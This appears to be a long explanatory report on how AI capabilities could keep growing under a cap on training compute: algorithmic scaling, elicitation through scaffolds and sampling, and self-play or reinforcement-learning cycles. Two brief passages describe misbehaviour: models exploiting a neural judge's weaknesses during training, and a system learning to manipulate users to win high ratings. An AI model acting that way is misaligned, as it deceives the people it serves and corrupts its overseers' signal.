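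The researchers also found that the improvements helped less in combination than their separate gains predicted. Multiplying those gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient in a direct comparison. They suggest that an ablation is like putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than a real Model T because the parts don't fit together, so the test exaggerates what the modern engine contributed. Even with generous allowances from other studies for better data and other inventions they could not test, the total gain was about 76-fold, or 1/290 of the gain they were trying to explain.

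They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes to see whether the gap widened. It did. In both designs, the avoidable part of the error falls as a power of training compute, but the exponent is 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. These exponents imply that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. At the scale of training runs in 2023, three factors make up the total gain:

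- 352-fold from the switch to transformers
- 3.7-fold from "Chinchilla" scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data
- 2.6-fold from everything else they included

Together these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. The first two depend on scale and account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the contrast as 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. The 2.5 figure is slightly higher than the one in the current version of the paper.

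A growing training budget can therefore make it look as if developers keep inventing better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who keeps the same transformer design and only makes the training runs larger. The developer's algorithms appear to improve by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. This kind of progress would stop if developers could no longer enlarge their runs.

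Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show how a cap could then produce a real plateau. The usual assumption is that capability is the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, C = A·T. The extreme version is

C = min(A, T)·T

Suppose A and T are both 100, so both formulas give a capability of 10,000. If researchers double A while a cap holds T at 100, the usual formula gives 20,000. The extreme formula still gives 10,000 because there is too little compute to make use of the better algorithms, and under that formula capability cannot exceed T² however good the research becomes.

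The experiments do not support anything this extreme. The transformer's advantage is smaller at small scale, but it does not disappear at any given scale. On these figures, a developer held at the 2023 level of compute from 2012 onwards would still have made the full 3,360-fold gain by 2023, most of it in one jump when transformers arrived in 2017. So a cap near today's frontier would not necessarily reduce progress to the small-scale rate of 1.5 times a year. It would remove the gains from using old inventions at larger scales and leave the gains from new inventions. If the past is a guide, large gains from new inventions would be rare, with long periods of slow improvement in between.

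The size of the effect is also very uncertain. The largest experiments used around five orders of magnitude less compute than the training runs of 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, their estimate of the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even though they kept the curves matched to the measured results at small scale. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers well but have done little of this for LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more secure, since it held under these changes to the exponents.

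The switch from LSTMs to transformers can't explain progress since 2023, because the leading models were already transformers by then. Gundlach and colleagues do not test later inventions, though they say that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, may also depend on scale. Epoch AI's Anson Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

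Another reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that developers may have found algorithms that work best in large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed budget. A long-lasting cap would give them a strong reason, and would do the same for AI systems that had to improve themselves with the same compute. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that research shifts toward making better use of whatever has become scarce.

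Anson Ho is more doubtful. He thinks large gains that need no extra training compute are probably hard to find, because otherwise researchers would have found them already. One reply, based on directed technical change, is that most researchers were not looking for them. But academic laboratories have always had small budgets, and they do look for methods that suit small runs. The modest progress at that scale is some evidence against the idea that a cap would lead to many such inventions, although these laboratories have had far fewer resources than an AI company and no large workforce of AI researchers. Such a workforce might also lack enough compute for its experiments.

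### What the gain is worth in capability

Cunningham and colleagues find that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7, or one natural-log unit. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A tenfold gain in efficiency therefore adds 6.5 × ln 10, or about 15 points. This is about a year of frontier progress, since Epoch AI puts the recent growth of the best score at 14 to 15 points a year.

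The 6.5 is probably too high because it comes from comparing all kinds of models, and those with more compute tend to be newer and have better algorithms too. Some of the gain attributed to compute therefore came from algorithms. Ho and colleagues saw this in their own data, where k was 0.22 when they compared all models and 0.168 when they compared only models in the same family. If 6.5 is too high by the same proportion, the right figure is about 5, and a tenfold gain adds 11 points. The table below gives both versions, rounded to whole points.

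| Efficiency gain per year | ECI points per year at 6.5 | ECI points per year at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3 | 2 |
| 2.1× | 5 | 4 |
| 3× | 7 | 5 |
| 6× | 12 | 9 |
| 10× | 15 | 11 |

Both columns assume that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable, which is exactly what Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

The conversion also provides a check on whether the estimates agree. Training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At 6.5 points per log unit, this growth alone would add 9 to 10 points a year. If the best score rises by 14 to 15 points a year, algorithms account for only 4 to 6 of them, an efficiency gain of about 2 to 2.5 times a year. At 5 points per log unit, the gain is 3 to 5 times a year. A gain of 10 times a year would fit only if training compute had grown much more slowly, by almost nothing at 6.5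 points per log unit or by at most about twofold a year at 5.

If training compute has kept growing as it did before, a cap on it would therefore slow progress in the best models to roughly a third or a half of its recent pace. If compute growth has already slowed as much as Anson Ho's observation suggests, most recent progress came from other sources, and a cap would slow it much less. Developers have published little since 2024 about how much compute they use to train their models, so it is hard to tell which case holds.

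## How much more a finished model can be made to do

Developers can keep improving a model after its training run ends. Most methods for doing this, known as elicitation, use so little training compute that a cap on the size of training runs would not affect them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such methods and estimated how much each one improved a model and how much it cost.

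### From prompts to light fine-tuning

Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model. A developer might add a few solved examples or ask for step-by-step reasoning. This requires no training, though longer prompts and answers take more compute.

Tools let a model search the web, run a program or use a calculator. The model may need a little training to learn when a tool would help, but each answer then takes about as much computing power as before.

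In a simple scaffold, the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. A more elaborate scaffold might have one copy of the model make a plan and another carry it out. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the scaffold also has to summarise or drop some of what came earlier. Good scaffolds take engineering time, and they can make a task cheaper or many times more expensive.

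With repeated sampling, the model answers the same question many times and a selection step picks one. This step can be a majority vote, a program that tests each answer, or a second model that judges them. The amount of computation rises with the number of answers.

Developers train models with reinforcement learning to make good use of longer reasoning, and the extra tokens then cost money every time the model runs.

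Light fine-tuning is a short period of further training on a small set of examples, and it need not raise the cost of running the model. OpenAI made WebGPT, for instance, by training GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a web browser to answer questions.

### What the gains are worth in training compute

These methods help with different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the gains into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches performance p, and an enhancement raises this to p*. If a model without the enhancement would need training compute C′ to reach p*, then

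compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example compares two versions of GPT-3, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, on mathematical word problems. Researchers fine-tuned the large model to give correct answers. They had the small model write 100 solutions to each problem, and a verifier (a copy of the model trained to predict whether a solution was right) picked the best one. The small model with the verifier did better than the large model, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore more than 26.

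The method saves a great deal of training compute, because training the verifier took only about 0.05 percent of the original training compute. But each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before, because the system had to write 100 solutions and check them all. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, this is about eight times what the large model needed to answer once.

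Most of the methods in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The one-time compute they required was typically less than 1 percent of the original training compute. The table gives one estimate for each of five kinds of method.

| Method | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | About 9× on some tests | None | Up to 10× |
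| Tools | Toolformer (calculator, search and others) | Over 20× on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Scaffold | LATS, which searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10× on coding | None | About 80× |
| Sampling and selection | Verifier | Over 26× on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Light fine-tuning | WebGPT | About 13× on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |

The gains apply only to particular tests. Toolformer did not get much better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. A high figure can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on a given test. For one hard mathematics benchmark, the calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of their estimates implausibly high. They ran no experiments and took their numbers from papers that introduced new methods, whose authors had good reason to choose tests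 on which those methods did well.

The survey is also old. Today's models reason step by step without being prompted, so developers cannot get that gain again. The survey is good evidence that cheap methods have improved performance on some tasks as much as a large increase in training compute would, but it is weaker evidence about how much more a model finished in 2026 can be improved.

### The same model in a different scaffold

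Recent tests with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, show how much memory can matter. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, OpenAI found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play grew too long. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output tokens.

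OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and it used the public games. But ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later found a similar effect on games it does not publish. In September 2026, ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave two scores for the same model on the same day. Its Standard harness lets any company's model carry forward notes of its own choosing, while its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and compressing long conversations. Astra's best scores were 62.7 and 99.9 percent. These came from different settings for reasoning effort, but the gap is large at every setting, and the better runs were also cheaper:

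| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, which the Standard harness takes away. The second harness restored it and did not teach Astra anything new. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness because it wants to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. But someone who used only that harness to decide whether Astra had passed human level would have badly underestimated it.

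Other tests have found smaller effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Excluding attempts spoiled by a software fault, the gap for Opus was 28 points. Starace registered the predictions in advance, which makes the study more credible than most. But the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. Starace also left reasoning mode off, so the results might differ for models as people normally use them.

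On Starace's harder tasks, Opus gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than the weaker Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, reports a case where the stronger models did depend less on them. On one set of software problems, GPT-4o scored from 23.2 to 38.8 percent depending on the scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2 to 77.6 percent. Both results make sense if a good scaffold matters most when a task is difficult for the model. On Starace's easier tasks, the gap between scaffolds for Opus was only 3 points once the spoiled attempts were left out.

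The choice of harness makes little difference to some models. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), the scores of GLM-5.1, an openly available Chinese model, varied by less than one percentage point across four harnesses, while another model's varied by 22.5 points. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that no harness was best for all ten models it tested. Extra features don't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the software company Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80 to 100 percent by cutting its tools from 15 to 2. Finding the right harness for a new model therefore takes trial and error, and some of the gains are likely to come well after its release.

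### More attempts and more time

Running a model for longer can also take it past its first measured level. Epoch AI tested Astra on 68 unsolved mathematics problems associated with Paul Erdős, and a computer program checked every proof. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Astra solved two problems when it had one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Further attempts with larger budgets raised the total to five. The first run cost about $20,000 and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, so about eleven times the spending brought two and a half times as many solutions.

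Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none would have been found under the original limit. Luck also played a part, because Astra failed on some attempts at each of the three. Epoch AI also varied the agent's setup, so the result does not isolate the effect of running time. All 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by late October, but many of those solutions came from a separate release of proofs by OpenAI and are little evidence of what Astra can do.

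*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) varied running time more systematically, on seven benchmarks. Newer models usually did better with large budgets, which let them solve harder tasks, so a test with a small budget may miss some of their improvement over older models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that small budgets can miss what models are able to do in cybersecurity. About 8 percent of its narrow tasks went unsolved until models could use at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million.

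Each further gain takes more compute than the last. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents between 100,000 and 100 million tokens and compared their progress with independent sampling, in which a system starts over each time and keeps its best result. If one system makes ten times as many independent attempts as another, its best attempt will beat the other's with odds of 10 to 1. Each further tenfold increase multiplies the odds by ten again, so steady gains require exponentially more compute. Agents that worked continuously did better than this at first, but their progress later slowed until starting again was more efficient than carrying on.

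Some models stop improving much sooner. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested an unnamed model on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The model had run out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failures, but a much larger allowance barely raised its success rate. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) made two models keep reasoning about mathematics problems by adding the word "Wait" whenever they tried to stop. Reasoning beyond about 12,000 tokens lowered their scores.

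### Whether the gains add up

Multiplying the five gains in the table of methods would give a factor of more than 600,000. Training compute has recently grown four to five times a year, and at that rate it would take eight to ten years to grow by the same factor. Nobody has seen a gain that large from combining cheap methods. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gains shrink when developers use several methods on the same task, but had too little data to measure by how much.

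The developers of AlphaCode, a system that solves programming problems, added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion parameters. The share of problems it solved increased from 6.7 to 12.2 percent overall, but the score rose after only three of the techniques and fell slightly after each of the others. The gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds can also overlap. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an experiment that trained a model while it worked inside various harnesses. The model gained 22.6 points in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, but only 0.6 in the harness made for it, probably because it already suited that harness.

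Repeated sampling is also limited because someone or something must recognise the right answer. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right exceeds 99 percent. But if no person or program can tell which answer is right, picking one at random still succeeds only 5 percent of the time. A majority vote will not help if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

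More attempts therefore help most in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work. A coding system can run its code, see what fails and revise it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls such refinement loops, which depend on feedback, the defining theme of work in 2025. Models are less good at providing that feedback themselves. *Finding the Right Fit* reports that agents' repairs succeeded when the harness returned useful information about an error, but that the agents' final checks, which used criteria they had made up, often missed real errors.

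Extra work also adds little when the whole approach is wrong. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that when agents tried to improve other models, more tokens helped them refine their initial strategy but did not lead them to a better one.

### The dispute over running costs

Running a model for longer may be too expensive to do widely, even when it works. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to work out how much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from better training and how much from longer answers. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that he assumed was its base. He used the trend between answer length and score to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would have scored with answers as short as the earlier model's. He credited any gain at that length to training, and the rest to inference compute.

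On one mathematics benchmark, training accounted for 6 percentage points of improvement and longer answers for 28, though the longer answers cost up to 30 times as much. Ord reports in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that longer answers accounted for 63 to 92 percent of the improvement across three benchmarks. These figures come from a single pair of models, and the two effects are not fully separate, because the earlier model could not have made good use of such long answers without the training.

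In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord then calculated an hourly rate for AI agents by dividing what they cost on each of METR's tasks by the time the task takes a person. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. xAI's Grok 4 cost as little as $0.40 an hour on tasks that suited it, but $13 near the limit of its ability. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour at its limit, where it failed half the tasks. Ord sees moderate evidence that even the hourly costs of the best performance are rising exponentially, but he used only a few models and warns that the price figures for OpenAI's models may be too high.

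Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first but argues that they soon get cheaper. It estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. For example, reaching 27 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark took 43 million output tokens with a model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. The reply concedes that benchmarks may overstate what small, cheap models can do and that the decline could slow.

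Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that a new model may cost more per task simply because it can do larger tasks. If it does an eight-hour task for the same fraction of the human cost as an older model did a one-hour task, it has improved without becoming less competitive with people. Ord's hourly rates already account for task size, so this objection weakens his second analysis less than it weakens cruder comparisons of total spending.

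Ord is probably right about the price of a new ability when it first appears, and Epoch AI about its price a year or two later. But part of the fall in cost comes from replacing old models with new ones, which a strict ceiling could slow. A cap on only the largest training runs would still allow this replacement, because developers could train smaller models to imitate larger ones. They could also keep improving the chips and software that run the models.

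### What this means for a ceiling

High running costs delay the wide use of an ability more than its first appearance. A company that could not afford to spend $350 an hour on every customer might still pay it for a few important research problems. A test of whether AI has passed human level therefore needs to measure what a model can do with a generous budget, as well as at the usual price.

The level that evaluators measure at release is a lower bound on what the model can do. METR treats its time horizons this way, and Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineering tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others. Davidson and colleagues suggest starting protective measures at a capability level below the one that causes concern, to leave a safety buffer.

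The right size for a buffer is hard to judge. If later methods gave a general improvement equivalent to using 5 to 10 times the training compute, the model would gain about 8 to 15 points on the ECI, or roughly six months to a year of recent progress. Most methods help with only some tasks, so the average gain would probably be smaller, while the gain in a field such as mathematics could be larger. Adding the full gain to the yearly gains from better algorithms could count part of it twice, because some estimates of those yearly gains already include reasoning and other post-training.

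For a finished model, the gains from any one method eventually run out, but new methods can appear years later, and a limit on the original training run would not prevent them. Developers held to a fixed training budget could also use their spare chips to run models. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences depend on whether companies use this compute mainly to serve customers or as part of a more complex training programme. In the second case, a company could use a lot of compute to generate answers once, then train the next model to produce them with much less.

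## Training beyond human level without new human data

A company can use extra computation to get better answers from a model, which researchers call amplification, and then train the model to give those answers directly, which they call distillation. Here the model learns from its own slower answers, not from those of a larger model. The company can then repeat both steps with the improved model. This cycle needs no human examples, so there is no obvious reason for it to stop at human level.

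### How the cycle works in Go

The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by learning from games between people. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), gave the new program only the rules and a neural network with random settings. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
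2. A search runs 1,600 simulations, mostly of moves that look promising, and settles on a move. This is usually stronger than the network's own first choice.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and records the search's preferences and the winner.
4. Training brings the network's immediate preferences closer to those of the search, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
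5. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second version, with a larger network, trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program of much the same design that had learned from human games as well as self-play.

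Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It played better at first and stayed better at predicting human moves, but the program that learned from self-play was beating it within a day and reached a higher final level.

The table shows ratings from a tournament between the programs. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

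| Program | Learned from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) gives top professionals ratings of about 3,600 to 3,800, although those ratings come from a different source and may not be strictly comparable. So even after 40 days of self-play, the network alone was probably weaker than the best people, though it was superhuman when combined with search.

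KataGo, a later program, follows the same pattern. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rates its network as a weak professional without search, but more than 600 points above the world's top player with 512 simulations per move. Each doubling of search raises the rating by about the same amount, whether the network is strong or weak. The training cycle depends on search continuing to help as the network gets stronger, because a network has nothing to learn from a search that no longer improves on it.

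Most of the computation goes into producing the games. If a game lasts about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run needed about 1.6 trillion simulations, while the network trained on about 1.4 billion positions, or one for roughly every thousand simulations. A cap that counted only the computation used to adjust the network would miss nearly all of the computation in the run.

Self-play can also leave odd gaps in a system's skill. Human Go players learn about ladders, a capturing sequence, very early, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only late in its training. In the KataGo paper, programs trained to find and exploit KataGo's weaknesses succeeded even though KataGo was superhuman. A system can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that its own games never exposed.

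### Expert Iteration and iterated amplification

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, gave the cycle a general form called Expert Iteration. A slow search is the "expert" and a fast network is the "apprentice" that learns to imitate it. In experiments with the board game Hex, an apprentice trained on about 400,000 positions was about as strong as the search it had imitated, winning 87 of 162 games. When the apprentice then guided a new search, that search beat the original one in 97 percent of games. Running the original search for twice as long gave a win rate of only 56 percent, so the apprentice's guidance helped much more than the extra computation.

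In each round, the network can at most catch up with the search that trains it, and how much of the gap it closes depends partly on its design. Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same games and found that two design changes each added roughly 600 rating points. Improvement therefore levels off if the search stops playing better than the network alone, or if the network can't learn what the search finds. In Go, neither happened until the whole system was well beyond human level.

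In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way to amplify a model without a game search. In this method, called iterated amplification, a model could break a question into parts, answer each part separately and then learn to give the combined answer directly. In his version, a person decides how to split the question and copies of the model answer the parts. As the model improves, the person can give it harder parts, so the two together stay ahead of the model alone.

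Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A simple program, rather than a person, split the questions. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But these problems were easy to split, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

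Expert Iteration uses an outside measure of success, such as who wins a game, but iterated amplification does not. OpenAI describes iterated amplification as building up a training signal instead of reinforcing one that already exists. One commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that somebody wins a game of Go even if both sides play badly, which stops the program's estimates from drifting away from reality. Nothing similar corrects a model that learns from its own combined answers, so its mistakes could build up. The most impressive results so far come from tasks with an outside measure.

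### From games to mathematics and code

With language models, repeated sampling can do the amplifying if a program checks the answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied this to DeepSeek-V3's base model without showing it any human examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer earned a reward if the final result was correct or, for programming problems, if the code passed a set of tests. (There was also a reward for following the required format, which the example below leaves out.) Training then gave each answer a score relative to the other 15:

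score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that question.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts. Its average score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking a majority vote among its answers raised this to 86.7 percent. The model also began writing longer answers, checking its own work and trying other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. It scored far above the average contestant, which is a weaker result than beating the best human mathematicians.

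This method still needs a supply of hard questions with known answers. Two projects from 2025 tried to remove that requirement. In Absolute Zero, a model writes small programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and running the code shows whether it succeeded. The model gets no reward for writing puzzles that it always or never solves. The trained model did better on mathematics and coding tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes mathematics problems for another, and the second copy's most common answer to each problem is treated as correct. This improved a small model's mathematics scores by about 6.5 points, but as the problems got harder, the share of those answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 percent.

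Formal proof is a much more reliable check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In 2024, it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion system solved a fourth. Together they earned a silver-medal score. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof made up variants and trained on them before it found a solution, so the training cycle continued during the test.

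A silver medal is within the human range, but GPT-6 Astra's solutions to previously unsolved Erdős problems go beyond existing human work. It is unclear how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning.

### Whether the training adds ability

Reinforcement learning might create new abilities or only make a model use its existing ones more reliably. In the second case, the original model would limit how far the cycle could go. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested which is true in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve more problems than the original even when both have many attempts.

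The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The pattern held across several model families, and in programming and visual reasoning as well as mathematics.

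An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises its chance on one to 80 percent and lowers its chance on the other to zero. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 2 to 40 percent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model has about a 92 percent chance of solving each, while the trained model solves only one.

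Lucky guesses could also have inflated the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. They checked the hardest questions the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model reached the right answer on 25 of these and gave valid reasoning at least once on 24. The trained model's figures were 25 and 23, so guessing does not seem to explain the result. They also found that the original models were already fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

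Researchers at Nvidia soon replied with an experiment called ProRL. They thought earlier studies had stopped training too early and used too narrow a range of tasks. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, logic puzzles and science questions. Single-attempt scores rose by about 15 points in mathematics and 55 points on logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed in every attempt. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original was already strong, the score over many attempts stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

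The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while longer and more varied training can add new ones. Neither study is strong evidence about today's leading models, which are far larger. Part of ProRL's gain on puzzles may have come from learning an unfamiliar format.

Even if training only makes a model more reliable, it can put much harder problems within reach. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model has a 50 percent chance of getting each one right. The model can already do each step, but it would solve the whole problem only about once in a billion attempts. At 90 percent per step, it would succeed about once in 24. It can then learn from the solutions it finds and move on to longer problems. Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence about a single round of training, but it does not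 show that repeated rounds would stay within the original model's limits.

### What the cycle depends on

The cycle works best when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. A proof might take days to find but seconds to verify. Without an outside check, the model has to judge its own answers, and it can improve only while it recognises good answers better than it produces them.

The check also has to get stricter as the problems get harder. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. The table shows how many of the accepted answers would be right.

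| Chance that an attempt is right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

A checker that works well at the model's current level could therefore be useless at the frontier of the model's ability, where the cycle most depends on it. Training makes this worse because it rewards any output the checker wrongly accepts. For this reason, Guo and colleagues avoided using another neural network to judge reasoning. They did use one to judge helpfulness, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training with it led the model to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

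The problems also have to stay at the right difficulty. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem has a 56 percent chance of getting at least one success in 16 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1 percent, that falls to under 2 percent, so the model would rarely learn anything. Self-play solves this because the opponent is always about as good as the player. In mathematics and programming, developers have to find harder problems or train a model to write them.

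### Why training on its own output need not ruin a model

A common objection is that models get worse when they learn from text that other models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and others demonstrated this effect, called model collapse, in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the output of the one before. The models made more and more errors, and rare kinds of text tended to disappear first.

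If you draw 100 random points from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 points from that curve, and so on, the variance shrinks by an average of 1 percent each round with the standard formula. This happens because a sample tends to be slightly less spread out than the curve it came from. After 100 rounds, only about 37 percent of the original variance is left on average.

The damage was much smaller when Shumailov and others kept a tenth of the original data in each round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and others then showed, also in 2024, that adding the new data to the old instead of replacing it can prevent collapse altogether. In a simplified model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If each round in that model instead adds an equal amount of new data and keeps the rest, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial level. Developers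 already have large stores of human text, so they can easily keep it and add new data to it.

Collapse is also less of a threat when a checker filters the output. In Shumailov's experiment, nothing separated good text from bad, so each round could only lose information. The winner of a Go game or the result of running a program adds information the model did not have. AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on its own games, and Silver and colleagues report that it improved smoothly throughout. Training with a checker can still cause a milder loss of variety. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems a model could solve within 256 attempts fell during training, even as its average score rose.

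### Which skills could pass human level

The cycle is most likely to go beyond human level in fields with fast, reliable checks. The last column of this table is a rough judgement.

| Field | What checks an answer | Could pass human level this way |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The winner | Already has |
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker | Very likely |
| Programming to a clear specification | Tests | Likely, if the tests are thorough |
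| Biology and materials | Laboratory experiments | Possibly, but slowly |
| Policy, strategy and good writing | People's opinions, or results years later | Unclear |

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar methods would help with protein folding and the search for new materials. But a laboratory gives feedback much more slowly than a game. Christiano and colleagues note that for problems such as economic policy, the true result might take years to appear, and any quicker measure might reward the wrong thing. They give the example of a system that is trained to get high ratings from its users and learns to manipulate them.

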